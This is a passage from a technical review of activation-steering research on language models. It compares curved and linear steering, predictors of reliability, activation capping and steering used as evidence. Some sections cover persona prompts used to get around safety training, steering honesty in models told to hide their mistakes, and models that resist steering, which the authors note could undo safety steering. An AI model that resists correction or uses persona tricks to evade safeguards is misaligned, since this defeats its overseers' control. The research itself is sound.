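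Raval and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. For four behaviors, they measured the largest increase in the probability of the multiple-choice answer that showed the behavior. For four traits, a judge model scored free-form answers from 0 to 100.

| Target | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
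| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humor | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball had a larger effect than linear steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice results. In Llama's free answers, linear steering was much better for humor and rudeness, and its average gain over the four traits was 49 points, compared with 28 for Curveball. In Phi's free answers, Curveball averaged 91 points and linear steering 80.

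The result for corrigibility in Phi is striking, but the linear baseline is suspiciously weak. Linear steering barely changed any multiple-choice behavior in Phi, yet it raised the same model's trait scores by 61 to 90 points. The linear strengths for the multiple-choice tests may have been too low, since α = 1 means a step of length one among the hidden states for linear steering but in feature space for Curveball. A fair comparison would match the two methods by relative strength or by damage to the text. The table reports the strength of the effect but not the coherence of the answers.

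Curveball also moves each token by a different amount and in a different direction, even at a fixed α. Raval and colleagues clustered Llama's hidden states for corrigibility and found that the best steering direction differed substantially between clusters. A single vector is therefore a compromise among these directions. Part of Curveball's advantage may come from choosing a suitable direction for each token, which a method that uses straight lines could also do.

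### Letting the direction change along the way

Another group of methods treats steering as motion. A rule assigns a velocity v(h) to every hidden state, and steering follows it for a time T:

dh/dt = v(h)

The simplest way to follow such a rule on a computer is Euler's method, which moves in the current direction for a short time, recalculates the direction and repeats. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *ODESteer* that ordinary addition is a single Euler step of size T.

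They choose the velocity from the ratio between two densities, p₊ for hidden states with the desired behavior and p₋ for states without it. The state moves in the direction that raises log(p₊/p₋) fastest. If both sets form round Gaussian clouds of equal width 1, this direction is

−(h − μ₊) + (h − μ₋) = μ₊ − μ₋

which is the usual difference of means. The hidden state h cancels, so the direction is the same everywhere, and taking many small steps gives the same straight line as taking one big one. To get a curve, ODESteer estimates the log-ratio with products of the state's entries, so the best direction depends on where the state is.

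The method scales each state to length one before calculating these products. If the velocity takes this scaling into account, it is always perpendicular to the state, because moving along the state's direction would not change the estimate. The exact path would then keep the norm constant, but would not generally be the great circle toward a fixed steering vector. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* also moves states over a sphere along a direction that depends on the state. It calculates this direction as a Schrödinger bridge, the most likely way for a randomly moving cloud of points to turn into another cloud.

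Zhao and colleagues separated the effect of a better starting direction from that of a curved path by comparing a linear method, ODESteer with one step, and full ODESteer with many steps. The scores below combine truthfulness and informativeness on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Linear method | ODESteer, one step | ODESteer, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 34.7 | 40.8 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.4 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
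| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4 | 62.1 | 63.2 |

A single step follows a straight line whose direction depends on the token's hidden state. This step provides 81% to 88% of the improvement, and following the curve adds 1.1 to 1.8 points. The same pattern appears in tests of helpfulness and toxicity.

In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) train a network to supply the velocity. Their method, FLAS, takes a concept described in words and moves each token's hidden state in three steps. Like Xenos and colleagues, Jin and colleagues combined a judge's ratings of the text into one score between 0 and 2. On Gemma 2 2B, FLAS scored 1.015 for concepts it had not seen in training, compared with 0.762 for asking for the concept in the prompt. On Gemma 2 9B, the scores were close, at 1.113 and 1.091. *UniSteer* (2026) also uses text to guide a flow through hidden states.

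The learned paths for different concepts start in a similar direction, then bend toward regions specific to each concept. In a ten-step version, the late steps pointed in similar directions, with cosines above 0.7, while the cosines between early and late steps were below 0.25. After the bend, increasing the time T mainly moves the state farther in the concept's own direction, along a nearly straight line.

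FLAS gained more from extra steps than ODESteer did. It scored 0.837 with one step, 0.970 with two and 1.015 with three, and more steps brought no significant improvement. But each step runs the trained network again, so three steps use three times as much computation as one. Testing a single step through a network three times as deep would show how much of the gain comes from the curve in the path. The language model receives only the final state, and the earlier states are intermediate results used to compute it.

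### Paths without a known order

Personas, unlike days, have no natural order, but there can be many of them. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) collected hidden states for about 2,000 personas, including professions and literary characters. The model answered 40 questions as each persona, and the persona's representation was the average hidden state minus that of the model without a persona. The researchers linked each persona to its nearest neighbors, treating links as longer in directions where personas rarely differ. A geodesic is the shortest route through this network, smoothed into a curve.

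To test whether these distances predict behavior, Xu and colleagues asked the model situational questions and found sets of three personas in which the second behaved much more like the first than the third did. In Llama 3.1 8B, geodesic distance correctly identified the more similar persona 68.2% of the time, compared with 62.1% for straight-line distance and 50% for guessing. Adjusting for common and rare directions without following the network gave 64.3%, and following the network without this adjustment gave 65.8%. Both parts therefore seem to help, but straight-line distance already provides most of the improvement over guessing.

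For steering, Xu and colleagues add a point from the curve to the hidden state instead of replacing it. They set the point's norm to a weighted average of the norms at the two ends, so the added vector does not shrink in the middle as an ordinary blend does. They report more coherent intermediate personas than with linear interpolation, mainly where the curve is furthest from the line. But their internal measure of coherence is the similarity between a persona's responses over 20 turns of dialogue, so repetitive responses would score well. The curve also passes through other personas, so halfway between a cautious doctor and a reckless pirate, the model might take on traits of a third character that neither endpoint has.

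A path can also follow a quantity measured from the model itself, such as its uncertainty about the next token. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to arrange hidden states by this uncertainty in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance, as the number of branches does in a tree. When uncertainty is high during a math problem, the method moves the state along a geodesic toward greater certainty. Steering at most a few percent of the tokens in a typical solution raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points in six combinations of model and benchmark.

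On 5,000 problems, steering corrected 134 of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers and made 86 of its right answers wrong. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that used ordinary flat distances. They applied it at the same tokens with edits of the same size, and it gave no average improvement over the unsteered models. This is a better control for geometry than most steering papers include, but the results concern accuracy in math, and the method does not move the model between two chosen behaviors.

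### What lies between honest and dishonest?

The best evidence for curved paths comes from concepts with a known order and single-token answers. Wurgaft and colleagues say that refusal, sycophancy and persuasion still need testing, and that it is unclear whether a single curve is the right description of such concepts.

Fitting a curve requires intermediate points. Two labeled groups, such as refusals and compliant answers, give only two centroids, and a natural cubic spline through two points is a straight line, so the method reduces to ordinary steering between two means. For sycophancy, one could ask a judge to rate many answers from 0 to 100 and average the hidden states at each rating. But a rating of 50 could describe mild flattery throughout or blunt criticism followed by lavish praise, and the average of the two might match neither. Intermediate points are even harder to define for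 honesty, because an evasive answer, a half-truth and "I don't know" all lie somewhere between a true answer and a lie, but not in any obvious order.

Replacing the last token's state works when the rest of the answer is one word, but it causes a problem in longer answers. When a model writes a paragraph, its hidden states need to carry information about grammar, the question and what it has already written, and overwriting each one with an average state would destroy most of that information. Adding the difference between two points on the curve would avoid this, but the difference suits only a state that starts near the first point. Curveball and the flow methods deal with this by calculating the change from each token's current state.

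The path may not matter if an engineer wants only the endpoint. The line and the curve from Monday to Thursday both end at Thursday's centroid, so an engineer who wants the answer "Thursday" can insert that state directly, and can do the same with Wednesday's centroid. Intermediate states matter when an engineer wants a partial effect, or increases the strength gradually without knowing where the right endpoint is. This is usually the case with abstract behaviors, for which nobody has yet fitted a curve like the one for weekdays.

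A curve would be most useful if it could supply states for which there are no examples. A simple test on the ages task would be to fit the curve to every tenth age only, steer to the positions in between, and check whether the model gives the missing ages. If it did so more accurately than with straight segments between the same centroids, the curve's shape would be improving the accuracy.

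## What this means for reliable control

Steering gives reliable control when it produces the intended change on nearly every input, by a predictable amount, and with little other damage. Choosing a better norm or path mainly makes the amount more predictable and reduces the damage. At high steering strength, a somewhat longer hidden state limits the harm to the model's predictions. Rotating every token's hidden state to the same concept score makes the steering strength more even across tokens. For concepts with a known order, such as weekdays, following a curve fitted to natural states gives better intermediate settings.

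Changing the path or norm leaves the steering vector v unchanged. An arc and a straight line both turn the state toward v, so both fail on inputs where v is the wrong direction. Much of the measured unreliability comes from the vector or from the model's response to it, and changing the path would probably not fix that unreliability.

### Inputs on which steering works backwards

Steering can work well on average and still fail on many inputs. Braun tested this in Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets about a model's behavior and personality. For each dataset, Braun made a steering vector from 250 pairs of answers, then measured on 500 other questions how much higher the model scored the answer showing the behavior than the other answer. Steering increased this difference on average but reduced it on about a third of all questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

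Two properties of the training examples predicted which datasets would steer well. The first is the cosine similarity between each pair's difference in hidden states and the average difference, which is the steering vector. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals when this similarity was higher.

The other is how well the two sets of hidden states separate along the steering vector. Braun measured this with the discriminability index

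d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the mean positions of the two sets along the vector, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If d′ is 2 and both sets follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the means puts 16% of the states on the wrong side.

Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which shortens their average, the steering vector. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset had the same norm, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable ones.

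Braun applied the same multipliers to every dataset without rescaling the vectors, so behaviors with short vectors were steered less strongly. This complicates the comparison, because weaker steering would shrink the effects even if the direction were right. But shortening a vector doesn't normally reverse its effect, so the link between disagreement and reversals is the better evidence.

Uneven norms are not the main cause of unreliable steering, since the norms of the activation differences, relative to their mean, were about equally spread out in datasets where steering worked well and those where it worked badly. Changing the prompts used to make the vectors didn't help much either. Braun tried seven kinds, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. For the same behavior, the resulting vectors had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they performed about equally well, and steering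 still shifted the model the wrong way on 29% to 43% of questions. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to describe some behaviors.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (total variance within the first set + total variance within the second)

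The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, the average effect per unit of the multiplier. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for the dataset or the layer. Agreement between pairs correlated with steerability nearly as strongly. A longer steering vector raises both the ratio and the effect per unit, so part of the ratio's correlation may also come from differences in vector length.

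To see what the ratio detects, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial hidden states from a known concept direction and a random mix of other features. The ratio correlated strongly (0.91) with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction, and only weakly (−0.33) with the number of other features present. A low ratio therefore probably means that the vector points partly at something other than the concept.

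*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no such relationship. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors and had a judge model rate its free-form answers. The correlation between the separation of the examples and the average trait score was −0.045. The paper describes the separation in one place as a difference in hidden states and in another as a difference in trait scores, but neither version accounts for the spread within each set. They also measured the level of the trait rather than its change from the unsteered model, so a behavior that the model often shows anyway could score well with a useless vector. Their result doesn't refute the multiple-choice findings, but it leaves open whether those predictors work for free text.

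### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, propose an explanation for why one vector works on some prompts and not on others. Take a prompt with state r, and let r_c be the state for a fluent text that expresses the target concept. The difference d = r_c − r is then the ideal steering vector for this prompt. The hypothesis treats it as a sum of changes in many concepts:

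d = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Each u is a unit vector for a concept, and each a is how much that concept changes. If a model has more concepts than dimensions, the vectors can't all be perpendicular. Most terms then have a part along d and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts must cancel because the terms add up to d.

A real steering vector is an average over many examples, so it differs from d. Gao and colleagues split it into a part along d (the cylinder's axis), a part in a plane perpendicular to d, and a remainder they expect to matter little. They choose the plane to contain the sideways part of the target concept and the main direction in which the other concepts' sideways parts vary.

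An angle gives the steering vector's direction within this plane. In some ranges of this angle, called sensitive sectors, the sideways part of the vector supports the target concept. In other ranges, it mostly promotes competing concepts, which delay or suppress the target.

These sectors differ between prompts. When there are more concepts than dimensions, different combinations of concepts can add up to the same d, and each combination can put the sectors in a different place. So knowing d and the steering vector is not enough to predict whether the sideways part will help.

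Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and Llama 2 7B Chat. When they reduced the part of the steering vector at right angles to d, the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. This fits the hypothesis, but reducing that part also shortens the vector, which may account for some of the extra stability.

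They then compared pairs of prompts. If d determined the outcome, prompts with similar d should begin to show the concept at similar steering strengths. The correlation between the similarity of two prompts' d and the gap between their strengths was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero, so similarity between prompts didn't predict steering success. The hypothesis predicts this result, but noisy measurements of the strength at which the concept first appears would also produce it.

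The maps of the cylinder around individual prompts are weaker evidence. To find the axis, Gao and colleagues optimized 20 vectors for the same prompt, starting from different multiples of d (from 0.1 to 2), and took the direction in which the resulting vectors varied most. Because the starting points differed only along d, the optimized vectors would tend to vary mostly along d regardless of the model's geometry.

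If the hypothesis is right, rotation can't remove the problem, because an arc toward the steering vector has the same sideways error as a line toward it. But the proof covers only predictions made from d and the steering vector. Predicting from the whole hidden state, or generating a steered answer and checking it, might still work.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

The direction that best detects a concept can be a poor one to steer with, though researchers often use it. Suppose that a concept adds 1 to the first entry of a hidden state, while unrelated noise adds the same random amount to the first and second entries. The best detector subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise. Steering along this direction would raise the first entry but also lower the second, which the concept leaves unchanged. Steering with the difference of means would change only the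 first entry, as the concept does.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a whole family of directions:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ describes how the hidden states vary within each set, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w corrects strongly for this variation, as a good detector does. When λ is very large, w is the ordinary difference of means.

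A direction could appear to steer better just because it disturbs the model more. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each direction until all of them changed the next-token probabilities on neutral sentences by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the direction that detected the concept best. This was also true in the four cases where rotating the state could change the probabilities by that same amount, so the pattern is not specific to addition.

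For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when detection and steering used matching texts. High probe accuracy is therefore a poor reason to choose a steering vector, and the difference of means is a sensible default.

### What steering does not add

Some behaviors depend on knowledge that a steering vector doesn't supply. Bas and Novak compared steering with asking Llama 3.1 8B to take on a role. The table gives the average trait scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

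| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Roles, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering roughly matched prompting on general tendencies but did much worse when the model had to use specific facts or vocabulary. Steering also made the output much less coherent, with an average coherence of 49 compared with about 88 for prompting. These averages seem to include strengths well past the useful range, so the loss of coherence at a well-chosen strength is probably smaller.

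An experiment on factual errors shows a similar limit. Sadeghi and Becker asked each model every question six times and studied the questions it never answered correctly. They called an error confident if at least four of the five random samples repeated the model's main answer, and uncertain if at most two did. Steering toward "unknown" made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on uncertain errors, but only 2 to 5 points more on confident ones. Steering also rarely corrected wrong answers, even when one of the other samples had been right.

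The same vector at the same strength has much less effect when the model's answer is already firm. Steering meant to prevent false statements would therefore help least with the errors the model repeats most consistently.

### Models that correct steered text midway

A steered model sometimes returns to its original task while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them toward unrelated features from a sparse autoencoder. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began an explanation of probability by listing body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. A judge scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

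Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart, so steering must have caused the restarts. These counts include only corrections that the model announced, not cases where it drifted back to the topic without comment.

McKenzie and colleagues then tested what triggers a correction. They gave the model an off-topic beginning and let it continue without steering. It tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these attempts succeeded. With steering on, it tried in only 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded in about half of them. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a correction, and steering makes one less likely.

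After a natural correction, the model's own recent on-topic words explain only roughly half of the recovery. With the same steering, text after a natural correction improved about twice as much as text after an on-topic passage of the same length.

Models corrected themselves most often when steering was slightly weaker than the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. Weaker steering rarely pushed the text off topic, and stronger steering led to repetition. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track when it went off topic raised its share of successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%.

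McKenzie and colleagues point out that resistance to steering could protect a model from hostile steering but could also undo steering meant to make it safer. But they steered with features unrelated to the prompt, so steering toward honesty or a friendlier tone may trigger fewer corrections. An engineer can check for corrections by reading whole answers, since a score based on the opening would miss a later reversal.

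### Setting the strength

Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) used relative strength to calibrate steering for an art installation, described in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*. In the installation, Llama 3.2 3B endlessly continues a Joseph Conrad novella about a ship in a storm. One of the artists rated all 529 paragraphs of the novella from calm to hurricane. The steering vector was the difference between the mean hidden states for the calmest and stormiest passages.

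The experiment covered all 28 layers at 8 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.5 times each layer's mean norm. Steering at these strengths turns a state at right angles to the vector by 3° to 27°. Each of the 224 settings produced 20 short continuations, half steered toward calm and half toward storm. A probe rated how stormy each continuation was, and a judge model rated its coherence from 1 to 5.

Steering had the most effect in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, where it also damaged coherence the most. Wei and colleagues therefore discarded every setting with an average coherence of 2.5 or less, then chose eight of the rest that covered the range from calm to storm. Without this filter, the probe could score broken text as an especially violent storm.

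The same two steps work for other behaviors. The first is to raise the strength until the text begins to collapse, and the second is to pick the best setting within a fixed limit on quality loss. The limit depends on the use. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, required at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered, well-behaved model. The installation's limit was much looser, since Conrad's own passages averaged 4.91 out of 5.

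A steering setting that works on short texts can still fail on long ones. When the installation's model kept writing from its own output for 529 passages, a judge marked 65% of the passages as degenerate with ordinary steering and 50% without steering. The judge counted a passage as degenerate if it was incoherent, drifted away from the story, or slipped into an assistant's voice.

Wei and colleagues got better control by generating one continuation for each of the eight settings at each step and keeping the one whose probe score was closest to the intended intensity. The rank correlation between probe score and intended intensity was 0.96, compared with 0.80 when they chose the setting in advance. They used the same probe to select and score these passages, which inflates the 0.96. But when the artist rated shuffled passages without knowing the intended intensity, the correlation was still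 0.88.

This takes eight times as much computation, but nobody has to predict how a particular input will respond. Rejecting passages that a second probe marked as degenerate reduced the number of degenerate passages by a factor of two to three in the longest-context runs, but it also lowered the correlation with the target from 0.96 to 0.79.

### Steering only outside a normal range

Constant steering also changes states that need no correction. An alternative is to leave a state alone until it moves outside a normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, call their version activation capping. Their vector v is the difference between the mean hidden state of a model acting as its usual assistant and the mean when it plays other characters. The method updates a state by

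h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

With v scaled to length one, h · v is the state's position along v. This version of capping sets a minimum for that position rather than a maximum. If the threshold τ is 10, a state at position 6 moves up to 10, and a state at 12 stays where it is.

To find the normal range, Lu and colleagues recorded the model's positions across 912,000 responses in which it acted as itself or as other characters. They then tried several percentiles of these positions as the threshold, and the 25th gave the best balance of safety and ability. They applied the cap at 8 of 64 layers in Qwen3-32B and 16 of 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts that used a harmful persona to get around the model's safety training, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60%. Scores did not drop on four benchmarks, including math and instruction following. Lu and colleagues appear to have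 chosen the settings using these same tests, so results on new tests might be somewhat weaker.

Herbster and colleagues used two related methods. Both leave a state alone if it lies above a boundary m between honest and dishonest examples. One moves every state below the boundary to a fixed target s. The other moves it by 2α(m − p), where p is its position, so that α = 1 reflects it to the same distance on the other side. At α = 0.5 the state lands exactly on the boundary, which makes capping at m a special case. With m at 0, s at 5 and α at 1, the methods have these effects:

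| Position before | After capping at m | After reflection | After moving to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All of these methods add a multiple of the steering vector and let the norm change. They improve on constant steering by choosing which tokens to steer and how far, which doesn't require moving the activation along an arc.

Herbster and colleagues tested their methods on Llama 3.3 70B with prompts that told the model to hide its own mistakes. Constant steering and the two selective methods restored honesty to similar levels, but constant steering damaged general ability more. In conversations of five to ten turns, it also produced the most repetition, and small changes in layer or strength made it fail. On MASK, a separate honesty test, the score rose from 53.6% without steering to 81.2% with the target method and 75.5% with reflection.

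These methods depend on correctly identifying what is normal. In Llama, states for neutral text often lay near or below the honesty boundary, so the target method moved the states of many tokens that had nothing to do with honesty, and the model's general ability declined. Reflection did less harm because it barely moves a state that lies just below the boundary.

Language creates a similar problem for capping. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured the usual assistant state of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Only the English state was above the threshold calibrated on English, so capping would alter the model's ordinary behavior in the other 30. The states for languages with less text on the web tended to be further below the threshold.

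The vector also changed with the language. The Spanish vector had a cosine of 0.91 with the English one, but the Swahili vector had a cosine of only 0.38 with it, even though two separate measurements in Swahili had a cosine of 0.89 with each other. An engineer therefore needs to measure the normal range, and perhaps the vector, on the kinds of text the model will process in use.

### Steering as evidence

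Researchers also steer models to learn how the models might behave. Strong steering can create a state that no prompt would produce, so the resulting behavior may reveal little about the unsteered model. When Lu and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma far away from the assistant end of their axis, both models wrote mystical, poetic prose. When asked where it came from while playing an economist, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo. The mystical style could be a persona that the models learned in training or an effect of pushing the state too far.

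One control is to steer with a random vector of the same norm. If it produces the same behavior, the behavior is a general response to disturbance and has little to do with the concept. But a random vector often disturbs the model less than a meaningful one of equal norm, as in Xu's analogy experiment, so this test is too easy to pass. Sadeghi and Becker used a stricter version, in which the random vector had to change predictions on neutral text as much as the steering vector did.

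Another check is to steer in both directions over a range of strengths. If the behavior is really linked to the concept, steering should raise it in one direction and lower it in the other, whereas general damage should shift it the same way in both. Varying the strength also shows whether the effect begins at low strength, where the states are still close to natural ones, or only near collapse.

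Yoo and colleagues combined several of these controls. They scaled the steering strength to the average norm in each language, steered in both directions, and compared the results with a random direction. They tested the model on harmful requests in nine languages, each with a prompt telling it to play a harmful character. The model gave clear and useful help with 51% of the requests when unsteered, 58% when steered away from the assistant end at a strength of −0.5, and 23% when steered toward it at 0.75.

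Collapse can't easily explain the increase, because broken text would not count as clear and useful help. It could explain part of the decrease, as it explained the drop in harmful answers at high strength in Cao and colleagues' experiment. A separate coherence score would show how much of the decrease comes from collapse.

McKenzie and colleagues used controls to test both whether models self-correct and why. They found 26 features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic text, and set them to zero during steering. This made restarts 25% less common but hardly changed the quality of first attempts. Setting random features to zero did not reduce restarts. They also tested ten steering strengths and repeated the main experiment with vectors made from Wikipedia text, which gave a similar rate of successful corrections (3.6%).

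The best way to check whether a steered behavior is natural is to look for it without steering. Lu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B play 275 different roles, recorded where its states lay along the axis, and then continued each conversation with a harmful question. The further the states lay from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Playing an angel and playing a demon moved the state about equally far from the assistant end, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. Position along the axis therefore predicts some of the model's natural behavior but doesn't determine it.
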